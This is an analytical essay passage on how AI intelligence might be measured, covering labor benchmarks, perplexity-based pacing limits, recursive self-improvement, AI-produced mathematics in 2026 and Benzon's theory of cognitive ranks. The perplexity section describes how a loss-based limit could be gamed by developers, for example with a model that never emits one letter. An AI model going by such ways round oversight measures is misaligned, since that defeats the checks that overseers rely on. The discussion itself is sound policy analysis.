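Robin Hanson, quoted by Benzon, takes "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Such an average is meaningful once someone specifies the tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real paid freelance projects and measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

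That is enormous progress for thirteen months, but its size depends on the measure. The share of successes grew more than sixteenfold, or about four doublings. The share of failures fell by two fifths, from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. The odds of success rose by a factor of 27, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If the share of successes kept doubling at the same pace, it would pass 100 percent around March 2027. Since a share of successes cannot exceed 100 percent, exponential growth on this measure must stop soon, whatever happens to AI.

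People have already misread the flattening of scores near the top of older tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, after which scores almost stopped rising. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating. Someone who treated MMLU scores as a measure of AI progress would have wrongly concluded that progress was slowing, when models simply had little room left to improve on the test.

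Each point on the Remote Labor Index represents one percent of its projects, so a forecast that machines will do 90 percent of them as well as professionals is clear. But that forecast covers only freelance projects of the kind in the index. The index can't show whether the same systems could run a laboratory or bring up a child, because it doesn't include those tasks.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

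Pachocki's proposal avoids having to choose tasks. In his November 2026 essay, he asks AI developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. The proposal rests on a theory of what makes the systems intelligent. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, an equivalence that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, and a program that compresses a very large and varied body of text must have picked up much of the order in what the text describes.

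Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) is a better scale than most because it has a true zero and a meaningful unit. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. At those losses, a million pieces of text would take about 1.43 million bits to store with the older model and 1.10 million with the newer one. The typical probability the models gave to the right next piece rose from 37 to 47 percent.

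Nobody would have guessed from a 23 percent reduction in loss that the newer models could do mathematics that had defeated people. A lower loss goes with greater ability, but the amounts don't correspond in any known way. The loss also has a floor, because no predictor can foresee everything a programmer will type. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists the unknown height of this floor as a difficulty. If the floor were zero, the models would have removed 23 percent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.70, they would have removed 79 percent. This is the scale problem in another form, since the same measurements could show a modest start or a nearly finished job, depending on where the floor is.

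Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and objects to it as the basis for a limit. One objection is that it misses what happens after pretraining, when developers reward a model for good answers, a stage known as reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. (The reference page *Epoch AI* warns that this version relies mostly on Anthropic's own tests, so its scores can't be compared with the public ones.)

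| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The clearest case is GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss of the four systems but scores below o1 and o3 on the index. A change of scale can alter the gaps between systems but not their order, so loss and the index cannot be two scales for the same quantity. They probably disagree because loss describes the raw model, while the index describes the finished product that people use. Using loss to measure the intelligence of those products would therefore get even their ranking wrong.

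Kaplan also objects that developers could move the number by changing how they mix the training data or format the test. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because perplexity becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that then occurs. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Comparing companies is already difficult because each measures loss on its own code. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights.

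His last objection is that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. This could be a good reason to oppose a limit, but it would apply even if loss measured intelligence perfectly. Larsen and colleagues share the worry that existing raw models may already be good enough to train into superhuman researchers, but they still think such a limit would do more good than harm. A metric can be useful for a treaty even if it doesn't measure intelligence.

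### Claims that need no scale

Chalmers argues without defining intelligence, an approach Hutter considers clever. The argument needs only some capacity that grows through its own use and brings other important capacities with it. This works if the capacity can be measured. Software efficiency can be measured because it has a true zero, and doubling it means that half as many chips can do the same work. The loop with returns to research above 1 is therefore well defined even without a unit of intelligence.

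But the difficulty then lies in the link between intelligence and other capacities. *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that Chalmers shifts between intelligence and design skill in his example of Turing. Turing stood out for his skill at designing computers, and some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without having that skill. If Chalmers replaces intelligence with design skill throughout, the example still fails, because the machines Turing designed had no obvious skill at designing anything. Thorstad is right that neither reading of the example supports the proportionality thesis.

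The word "proportionate" in that thesis is ill-defined, because a 10 percent gain in intelligence means nothing on a scale without a true zero. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence by the distance between a person and a mouse is also ill-defined, because ranking minds by intelligence doesn't measure the distances between them. The same objection applies to Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months. Defenders of these ideas would have to name a scale and then explain, as Thorstad asks, why a doubling on it should bring the powers they expect.

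This objection does not apply to every prediction about intelligence. "Bald" has no exact definition in numbers of hairs, yet a prediction that a man will be bald by sixty can be true. Lewis gives the example that Zinedine Zidane was a better footballer than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, although footballing ability has no unit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) can likewise report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of AI models are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

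Good's prediction of a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity needs no unit of intelligence, and one can check it task by task. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends following progress in a similar way, by naming important milestones and watching for them, or by comparing the work of two models side by side. "Far surpass" is vague, and people will argue about borderline cases, but a machine that did in an afternoon what the best research institute could not do in ten years would not be a borderline case. The activities would have to include forming concepts that nobody has had before, which no benchmark with an answer key tests directly.

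## Can a machine reason its way to concepts it does not have?

In *Redefining the Coming Singularity*, Benzon doubts that a machine could form concepts it lacks merely by thinking faster. He argues that the largest advances in knowledge replace the ontology, his term for the basic kinds of things and relations in which people state what they know. A machine that works faster within its ontology only gets more results of the kind it already had. This argument is much harder to answer than his comparison with a flight to Mars.

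### Benzon's argument, premise by premise

Benzon starts from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. In Piaget's view a ten-year-old does more than know extra facts: she reasons in forms that a five-year-old lacks, and she built those forms on top of earlier ones. Benzon thinks that cultures have gone through similar steps, which he calls cognitive ranks. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

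1. The greatest advances in knowledge replace the conceptual framework instead of adding facts to the old one.
2. Faster work within a framework does not by itself produce the next one.
3. Nobody can program the next framework into a machine, because nobody has it.
4. So a machine that is to go beyond human knowledge must build its frameworks itself, one on top of another, as people do.
5. Each new framework takes a lot of thought and time.
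6. So speed alone will not carry a machine to superintelligence in one leap.

His example is physics. Aristotle's rule for a moving body, put into modern symbols, is roughly

*v* = *F*/*R*

where *v* is the speed, *F* the force that moves the body and *R* the resistance of whatever it moves through. A force of 10 against a resistance of 2 gives a speed of 5. With no resistance the rule gives no finite speed, and Aristotle took this as a reason to think that empty space is impossible. A computer that applied the rule a trillion times a second would predict a great many speeds, and it would still have no way to describe motion in a vacuum.

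For the same body, Newton's mechanics gives

*m dv/dt* = *F* − *Rv*

Force now changes the speed instead of maintaining it, and the mass *m* determines how much force a given change takes. If *m* is 1 and the body starts from rest, its speed climbs towards 5 and comes within 2 percent of it after two seconds. Without resistance, the speed rises by 10 every second but stays finite. Setting *dv/dt* to zero in Newton's equation gives Aristotle's rule, but Newton's equation can't be derived from Aristotle's rule, which contains neither mass nor acceleration. This fits Benzon's general claim that an old framework can express new ideas only as crude approximations.

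The step to quantum mechanics is similar. In classical physics, a particle has a definite position and velocity at every moment, and an electron circling a nucleus should radiate its energy away and fall in almost immediately. A faster computer using classical physics would calculate this fall more precisely. Quantum mechanics replaces the orbit with a wave function, which gives the probability of finding the electron in each place. Under this description, atoms are stable.

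The example establishes that speed alone is not enough. But the second premise can be read more strongly, as saying that reasoning that starts in one framework can never end in another, and this is false of people. Newton studied Aristotle as a student, and the founders of quantum mechanics learned Newton's physics first. Erwin Schrödinger reached his equation partly through an analogy between mechanics and optics that William Rowan Hamilton had worked out within classical physics almost a century earlier. Benzon agrees that people have to think a new system of thought into existence. Without the strong reading, he has a reason to call the conventional picture unsupported, but he cannot show that it is incoherent.

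On the weaker reading, something besides speed is necessary. Judging from the history, it might be observations that the old framework gets wrong, mathematics from another field, and a willingness to examine one's own assumptions. None of these is obviously out of a machine's reach, and a machine that had them would also benefit from its speed, at least in the part of the work that is thinking.

One part of the fourth premise has already failed. Benzon wrote that a machine would have to begin with an infant's world of sensation and movement and work up through every layer, since nobody has gone straight from grade school to quantum mechanics. Even a machine that went through Piaget's stages, he thought, would get only as far as "a boisterous adolescent with ridiculously fast calculating skills". Language models had no infancy and learn from text that contains Aristotle, Newton and quantum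 mechanics side by side, yet they can solve problems in all three. Benzon was right that nobody would program these frameworks in by hand, but language models could learn them because people had written them down. His argument still stands for frameworks that nobody has written down yet.

### What a closed program cannot gain

The strong reading lacks a proof, and information theory might seem to supply one through algorithmic information, also called Kolmogorov complexity. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) defines the amount of information in a string as the number of bits in the shortest program that starts with a blank memory, outputs the string and stops. A row of a million ones contains very little, because its program needs only an instruction to print ones and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly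 contains about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Now let a program *P*₁ write a successor *P*₂, which writes *P*₃, and so on, with no input from outside and no random numbers. Anyone who has *P*₁ can produce the *n*th program by running the chain and stopping at the right place. A description of *P*ₙ therefore needs only *P*₁, the number *n* and a fixed instruction to run the chain:

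*K*(*P*ₙ) ≤ *K*(*P*₁) + log₂ *n* + smaller terms

The main term allows a gain of about 20 bits (less than three characters of text) after a million generations and about 30 bits after a billion.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports a proof of this kind by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Mahoney gives the programs a goal, a function that scores their outputs, and counts one program as an improvement on another if its score gets ahead and then stays ahead. In a series of such improvements, the algorithmic information of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*. Yampolskiy infers that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

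That inference goes beyond the theorem, which limits how long the shortest description of a program can become, not how well the program performs. Suppose the goal is to print a large number, and the *n*th program prints *n*. Each program beats the one before it and the improvement never ends, yet the information in the programs grows only as log *n*. A popular version of the argument, which *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes from a Twitter user, has the same gap. It defines intelligence as the ability to predict correctly but measures each predicting program by the length of its shortest description, even though a short program can predict better than a long one.

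In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a short program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, by definition it contains hardly more algorithmic information than the program. But anyone can raise a machine's algorithmic information as much as they like by filling its memory with random bits, and the machine learns nothing from them.

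The measure also fits badly with Benzon's idea of progress, because a new framework often shortens the description of what people know. Newton's laws covered planets, tides and falling stones, which had needed separate rules. If more bits meant better concepts, this shortening would count as a loss. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) tries to connect information with concepts by contrasting two kinds of system. One is a closed rewriter such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which replaces its axioms only with theorems that follow from them. The other keeps adding distinctions that no fixed program could compute from the system's history. But the paper assumes that these distinctions keep arriving and does not prove that any actual machine supplies them.

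Yampolskiy also offers a shorter proof that does not involve information. If a program can write a more intelligent one, it can already solve anything the new program can, by writing that program first, so nothing has improved. The proof works only if we ignore time. A program that needs a thousand years to write a good theorem prover can eventually prove whatever that prover proves in a minute, but nobody would call the two equally capable.

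Reasoning still has a limit, because no program can decide correctly, for all programs much longer than itself, whether they ever stop running. Yudkowsky accepts that a closed mind could never get past this limit, but he doubts that observing the outside world would help, since no observation could justify an answer the mind could not have worked out itself. He imagines a 400-bit program that generates a universe with a civilization spanning many galaxies. That civilization as a whole would contain only 400 bits of algorithmic information, far less than one human brain, but would know vastly more mathematics than we do.

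### Opening the loop

A self-improving machine need not be closed in the first place. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, compare loops that differ in who or what decides whether a change is an improvement. In a closed loop, a model produces text and its successor learns to imitate that text. If *Q* is the old model's distribution over texts and *R* the successor's, the successor's average loss is

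*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

The first term depends only on the old model. The second measures how far *R* departs from *Q*, and is zero only when the two are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, but with a finite sample we can't expect even that. If each generation is 100 draws from the one before, the chance that two random draws differ falls on average by 1 percent per generation, so it halves in 69 generations.

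The loop is no longer closed once something independent of the model can reject its output. This is why AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games, and why a theorem prover can learn from its own proofs if a separate checker throws out the invalid ones. Outside data can also make up a shrinking share of each update and still drive the error towards zero, if that share shrinks slowly enough. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, if outside data make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, only a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 updates. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error never goes away.

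Existing systems behave much as this analysis suggests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that loops in which a model criticises and revises its own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and that revision without outside feedback often makes the answers worse. Even systems that rewrite their own code rely on benchmarks that people supplied. Zhang and colleagues connect this with von Neumann's theory of automata. He thought that automata below a critical size could build only simpler ones, while those above it could build ones "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". By complexity he meant the ability to do difficult things, which is much closer to what Good needed than program length is.

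Computation can provide information even without new data. Suppose a file has 1,024 places, one holding a 1 and the rest zeros. The file fixes the position of the 1, which amounts to 10 bits of information. Someone who reads only half the file has an even chance of finding the 1 and gaining all 10 bits. If they don't find it, they have halved the possibilities and gained 1 bit, so the average gain is 5.5 bits. Reading the rest supplies the other 4.5 on average, though the file has not changed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies a similar idea to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules and training method fit into a small program, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. By the ordinary definition, almost none of this information is new, because the small program already implied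 it. The paper instead counts the information that an observer with limited computing time can use, and by that definition a deterministic program can create a great deal.

Mathematics is the extreme case. The usual axioms fit on a page and imply every theorem proved from them. If a closed system could learn nothing that its starting point already implied, mathematicians working from those axioms would have learned almost nothing.

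Benzon can still reply that the examples with a clear standard of success are the easy ones. Zenil and colleagues concede that in open-ended science the standard may have to improve, since researchers must decide what to measure and which apparent regularities come from their instruments. Finding good concepts in mathematics raises the same problem, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs but doesn't test whether a definition is useful.

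### Search, construction or framework?

The AI results of 2026 make it possible to test the argument in the field where checking is easiest. They could show three abilities. The first is better search, which finds an object or a proof by an existing method. The second is building something new of a kind the field already used. The third is creating a new framework, which changes the terms in which people pose problems, so that old results look different and other questions open up.

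The elliptic-curve records are a clear case of better search. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of solutions in fractions is. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that between August and November AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They did not settle whether ranks have an upper limit, the question that interests most people in the subject.

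The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture involved more. Imagine a map whose countries each need one of a fixed set of colours, and a list of rules, each linking two countries so that the colour of either fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by picking a colour for one country, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if they clash. Subhash Khot conjectured that when a few rules must fail, and there are enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell maps on which some colouring obeys 99 percent of the rules from maps on which none obeys as many as 1 percent. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If Khot was right, the standard approximation methods for many practical problems are already about as good as any efficient method can be.

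*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof, which OpenAI released on 6 October with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She writes that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and calls the construction recursive. A code here is a way of writing out a short answer at great length, so that a few random checks can expose a false one. The long code, a standard choice, records the reply to every yes-or-no question about the answer. If the answer is one of ten colours, there are 1,024 replies. A noise test checks how consistent the replies stay under small random changes.

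Moshkovitz says the new code is neither the long code nor the short code, and she compares it to the work of aliens. The code is a surprising new construction, but it is weaker evidence of a new framework, because researchers had for decades combined codes with tests to prove that problems are hard, and the new code plays a familiar role in the proof. She also suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist. Other researchers were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

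How far away a problem seems is a poor guide to whether it needs new concepts. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in January he expected the conjecture to take another ten to twenty years. Barrier results give a firmer test. They are theorems showing that a whole class of techniques cannot settle a given problem, so any solution must use something outside that class. Gasarch would like such theorems for known techniques in general, which would make it possible to prove that a problem needs new ideas. However, a technique from outside the class might still be a modest variation on known ones.

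### The Erdős problem and the route not taken

A less famous result comes closer to a change of framework. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with the primes. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all members of a primitive set are very large, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a* cannot be much more than 1. The best bound previously proved was about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture with a method that grew out of an autonomous run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

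The method turns the problem into one about random journeys. Each step divides the current number *n* by a randomly chosen factor *q*, which is a power of a prime *p* and has probability log *p*/log *n*. From 12, the journey goes to 6 or 3 with probability 28 percent each, and to 4 with probability 44 percent. The probabilities at each step add up to 100 percent because the logarithms of a number's prime factors add up to the logarithm of the number. Every stop on the journey divides the stops before it, so a journey can visit a primitive set at most once, and the probabilities of visiting its members add up to at most 1. One can arrange the journeys so that they pass through a large number *a* with probability very close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which gives the bound.

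Looking back, Alexeev and colleagues find that much of the work since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935 implicitly used a different journey, one that always removes the largest prime factor and so runs from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. For this journey, the statement corresponding to the conjecture is false by a factor of about 1.78, which helps to explain why the usual approach stalled. The model instead used random journeys weighted by the logarithms of primes, a combination that mathematicians had overlooked for ninety years.

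Both parts of the combination were old. The weights come from a function that Hans von Mangoldt introduced in the nineteenth century, and random processes of this type have been standard since Andrey Markov. But Alexeev and colleagues use the method for much more than the problem that led to it. They give a short proof of a related conjecture about primitive sets, settle a revised form of another, and prove a 1966 conjecture about chains of divisors. People supplied the random process and two of the lemmas for one of these proofs, and they rewrote and checked the final versions of all of them.

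The Unique Games proof is far more important, but this one has done more so far to change how people in its field pose questions. The model and the mathematicians made this change of framework together, and it is a small one, if it is one at all. Its ingredients were old, but that doesn't matter much, since Schrödinger's were too. Whether a combination of old ideas becomes a framework depends on what people later do with it, and that is hard to judge within months.

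Several of OpenAI's October results are similar. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a broad strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper containing the proof presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari said that no one had imagined proving so strong a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Another of the October papers proves that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a formula of the necessary kind to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the proof does not use one.

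### What the number of solved problems can show

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts how many well-known problems fell during this period. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The earlier record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis was among the problems solved: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November, working with internal Claude models.

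Counterexamples make up a minority of AI's results, which rules out the simplest version of the view that AI only searches. Among the 300 most-discussed problems in the count, they made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues find almost the same share, 78 out of 372, in OpenAI's October release. But a long proof can also come from a search through known methods, and the share of counterexamples would not reveal that.

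The count also leaves out every question that needs a new framework to ask, because an open problem gets onto the list only if people can already state it in terms they have. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, ranks one of his own theorems as his second best although it is "shockingly easy to prove". The work was in finding the preliminary definitions. Once he had them, the proof took a few pages, but nobody could have set the theorem as an open problem beforehand.

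The problems that AI fails to solve may be more informative than those it solves. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), when the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away many of the obscure ones and leave a core that marks the limits of our knowledge. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems in its October run, at an average of about three hours of computing each. The rest may need new concepts or only more computing time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a central conjecture from the 1970s about the difficulty of computing with polynomials. Two proofs on one day suggest that the necessary ideas were within reach of existing mathematics. But independent discovery doesn't rule out a new framework, since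 Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently.

Researchers who have worked with the systems credit them with ideas. The computer scientist Amit Sahai writes in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026) that they are already producing "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than quick calculation. The Erdős proof and the strange code in the Unique Games proof support him. Benzon's argument allows for many new ideas within a framework, but it becomes less useful as a forecast. If machines can settle a third of the best-known problems in mathematics within the frameworks people gave them, they can go far beyond us before they need a new one.

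### Hassabis's test

According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis has proposed a more direct test of whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravitation that Einstein completed in 1915.

Benzon could hardly object to the choice of general relativity, because the theory changes what kinds of things there are. For Newton, gravity is a force between bodies in a fixed space. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest available path. The theory's ingredients were already available in 1911. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed the calculus for it, and Einstein had argued that one cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration within a small enough laboratory. Astronomers also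 knew that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein needed hardly any new observations after that, so the test is whether a machine could get from one framework to another mainly by thinking.

A system that passed would refute the strong reading of Benzon's second premise for machines, as Einstein did for people. It would have to find the field equations and correctly calculate both the 43 arcseconds for Mercury and the 1.7 arcseconds by which starlight bends when it grazes the sun, which is twice what Einstein calculated in 1911. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, and a system restricted to texts from that time would have far less to learn from than current models do.

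The wording of the question also matters. Asking for a theory in which gravity is geometry would reveal the new framework. Asking for an explanation of Mercury's orbit could lead the system to the answers that astronomers of the time had tried, such as an unseen planet or a cloud of dust near the sun. A stricter test would give the system the physics journals up to 1911 and let it choose which problem to work on.

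## Singularities as changes in how people think

Einstein took about eight years to get from Newton's theory of gravity to his own. Decades more passed before ordinary physics students learned about curved space in a single term. Benzon is mainly interested in this slower change, from what one person can think to what many people routinely think. With the linguist David Hays, a pioneer of machine translation, he developed a theory that human cultures have gone through only a few such changes, which he calls singularities.

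### Four cognitive ranks

Benzon and Hays developed their theory after reading Walter Wiora's *The Four Ages of Music* (1965), which separates the music of peoples without writing, of the ancient civilizations, of the West since the Renaissance, and of the twentieth century. They noticed that science, government, marriage and painting seemed to divide at the same places, and concluded that changes in thinking explained all these divisions. Their theory describes four levels of thinking, called cognitive ranks, each built on the earlier ones.

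| Rank | Process | Mechanism | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstraction | Metaphor | Speech |
| 2 | Rationalization | Metalingual definition | Writing |
| 3 | Theory | Algorithm | Calculation |
| 4 | Model | Control | Computation |

The process is a kind of thinking. The mechanism is the way of handling abstract ideas that makes this thinking possible, and the medium is what lets people teach it and use it every day.

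People without writing make abstract ideas out of metaphors. A proverb about a leaking boat can be about neglect in general, though nobody has defined neglect. People with writing can define one abstract word using others, which Benzon and Hays call metalingual definition. A philosopher explains charity in terms of reward, and reward in terms of something else, and accepts the definition if all the explanations are consistent. An algorithm is stricter, because anyone who follows the steps gets the same result and can check other people's. Control means choosing which procedure to run next, as a program does when it tests a result and branches. In Benzon's account, earlier scientists looked for the one true theory of nature, whereas scientists who think in terms of control treat a theory as one model among several and can readily consider many.

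People move from one rank to the next by what Piaget called reflective abstraction, in which the tools of earlier thought become the objects of later thought. *Redefining the Coming Singularity* repeats Benzon and Hays's summary: "The new thinker can think about what the old thinker thought with." For example, a logician studies what algorithms can and cannot do, including the kind a merchant follows to multiply.

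A culture has the rank of the highest kind of thinking that a substantial fraction of its people can use. That fraction may be as small as a managing elite, but it must be more than a few geniuses. Everyone else goes on thinking at the lower ranks, as the elite also does much of the time. The medium matters because it makes a system of education possible, so that people of ordinary talent can learn what once took an exceptional mind. *The evolution of cognition* (Benzon and Hays, 1990) treats abstraction as universal and places the first rationalization in ancient Greece, the first theory in Renaissance Italy and the first model building in twentieth-century Europe.

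### Plants and animals at each rank

In *Botanical classification and the theory of evolution* (2026), Benzon follows one subject, the classification of living things, through all four ranks. (Some of the key passages are by Anthropic's Claude, with which he discussed it.)

Anthropologists have found that peoples without writing usually have words for fish, birds, snakes, trees and vines but none for "animal" or "plant". Yet their grammar distinguishes the two, since only an animal can be the subject of a verb like "look" or "run", though both can grow and die. Benzon suggests, in what he admits is speculation, that the general words are missing because people sort living things by how they look. A trout looks more like other fish than like any bird, but no comparison of looks would group trout with rats and leave out pine trees.

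People began to make lists once they could write, and someone reading down a list can notice that all the names in one part take verbs that the others do not. Aristotle turned such differences into a system. In his system, plants have a soul that lets them grow and reproduce, animals can also sense and move, and human beings also have reason. Later thinkers added minerals at the bottom and angels and God at the top, forming what historians call the Great Chain of Being. The scheme was coherent, although nobody could check its claims about angels.

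From the late fifteenth century, European naturalists began to ask whether the plants around them were the same ones the ancients had described. To answer, a botanist in Florence had to describe a flower so that a colleague in Paris could recognise it. Botanists therefore developed standards for drawing and description, and collected dried specimens. Carl Linnaeus, who published his system in 1735, classified plants by the number and arrangement of their stamens and pistils, a rule that different people could apply with the same result. He could hardly have done this much earlier, because Rudolf Camerarius showed by experiment that these were sexual organs only in 1694. Benzon counts Linnaeus as a Rank 3 thinker.

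Linnaeus organised what he knew by grouping species into genera and genera into larger groups. Darwin asked why living things fall into groups within groups at all. He answered that they descend from common ancestors along branching lines, so the classification is roughly a family tree. This explanation needed a new kind of object, a line of descent that stays in some sense the same while its members change from one species into another. Nobody can watch that happen as they can watch a child grow up, so Darwin had to infer it from fossils, anatomy and the places where species live.

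This is a good illustration of reflective abstraction, especially in the step from Linnaeus to Darwin, but it fits the rest of the table badly. The medium of Rank 3 is calculation, but Linnaeus did little more than count. The medium of Rank 4 is computation, but Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, more than eighty years before anyone built an electronic computer. Benzon can reply that a medium only makes a way of thinking common, so it may arrive after the first people to think that way. But at Rank 2 the medium came first, since people in Mesopotamia were writing some 2,500 years before the Greek philosophers.

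### Whether the numerals did it

Calculation is the theory's most important case, because Benzon and Hays trace the Renaissance to decimal arithmetic, while many historians trace it to the printing press. They quote the historian Henri Marrou in the passages of their 1990 paper that Benzon reprints. Marrou found that ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division were far beyond any primary school in the Hellenistic world. Educated adults worked out sums one case at a time. With ten digits and place value, a child can multiply 47 by 36 by adding four small products (7 × 6, 40 × 6, 7 × 30 and 40 × 30) to get 1,692, and the same rule works for numbers of any length.

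Benzon and Hays think this changed how people saw the world as well as how they kept their books. A calculation follows fixed rules and comes out the same for everybody, so it gave people an example of a world that does not depend on the observer. Experimental science treats nature the same way. *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* (2026), a dialogue between Benzon and Claude, includes their account of what came next. India had the arithmetic but, as they see it, little interest in machinery. The Chinese had clockwork in the eleventh century but never came to think of the universe as a clock. Northern Europeans already had mills and clocks when the arithmetic reached them, and combining the two suggested that the universe might be a great machine.

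There are other explanations for the late arrival of written arithmetic. The philosopher Dirk Schlimm and the psychologist Hansjörg Neth built computer models of people adding and multiplying in both notations, and report in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* that Roman numerals are much better for calculation than their reputation suggests. To multiply XXXXVII by XXXVI, one can multiply each symbol in the first number by each symbol in the second and collect the results. That takes 35 products instead of four, but each is easy (X times X is C), and there is less to memorise. The Romans may have lacked something cheap to write on. East Tennessee State University's *Early Computing* summarises the historian Howard Eves's view that the delay arose because papyrus and parchment were too valuable for scratch work. Eves discounts the idea that the older numerals were too hard for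 the mind.

This weakens Benzon and Hays's argument but doesn't refute it. Modern researchers devised the Roman method used in the models, so the models don't show that any Roman taught it. If cheap paper and explicit rules spread together, thinking may have changed as Benzon and Hays say it did, but the numerals may have mattered less than they suppose.

In the twentieth century, arithmetic itself became an object of study. The logician Kurt Gödel encoded statements about numbers as numbers. If the symbols in a short formula have the codes 3, 1 and 2, the formula becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and anyone can recover it by factoring 600. Gödel used such codes to construct a statement that is true but cannot be proved from the axioms of arithmetic. Alan Turing then described the simplest machine that could carry out any calculation, and proved that there are questions it can never answer. In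 the dialogue, Claude attributes Gödel's coding to place-value notation. This is a mistake, because the coding relies on prime factors, which are the same whether the number is written as 600 or as the Roman numeral DC. Decimal arithmetic led historically to Gödel's work but was not logically necessary for it.

### The view from before

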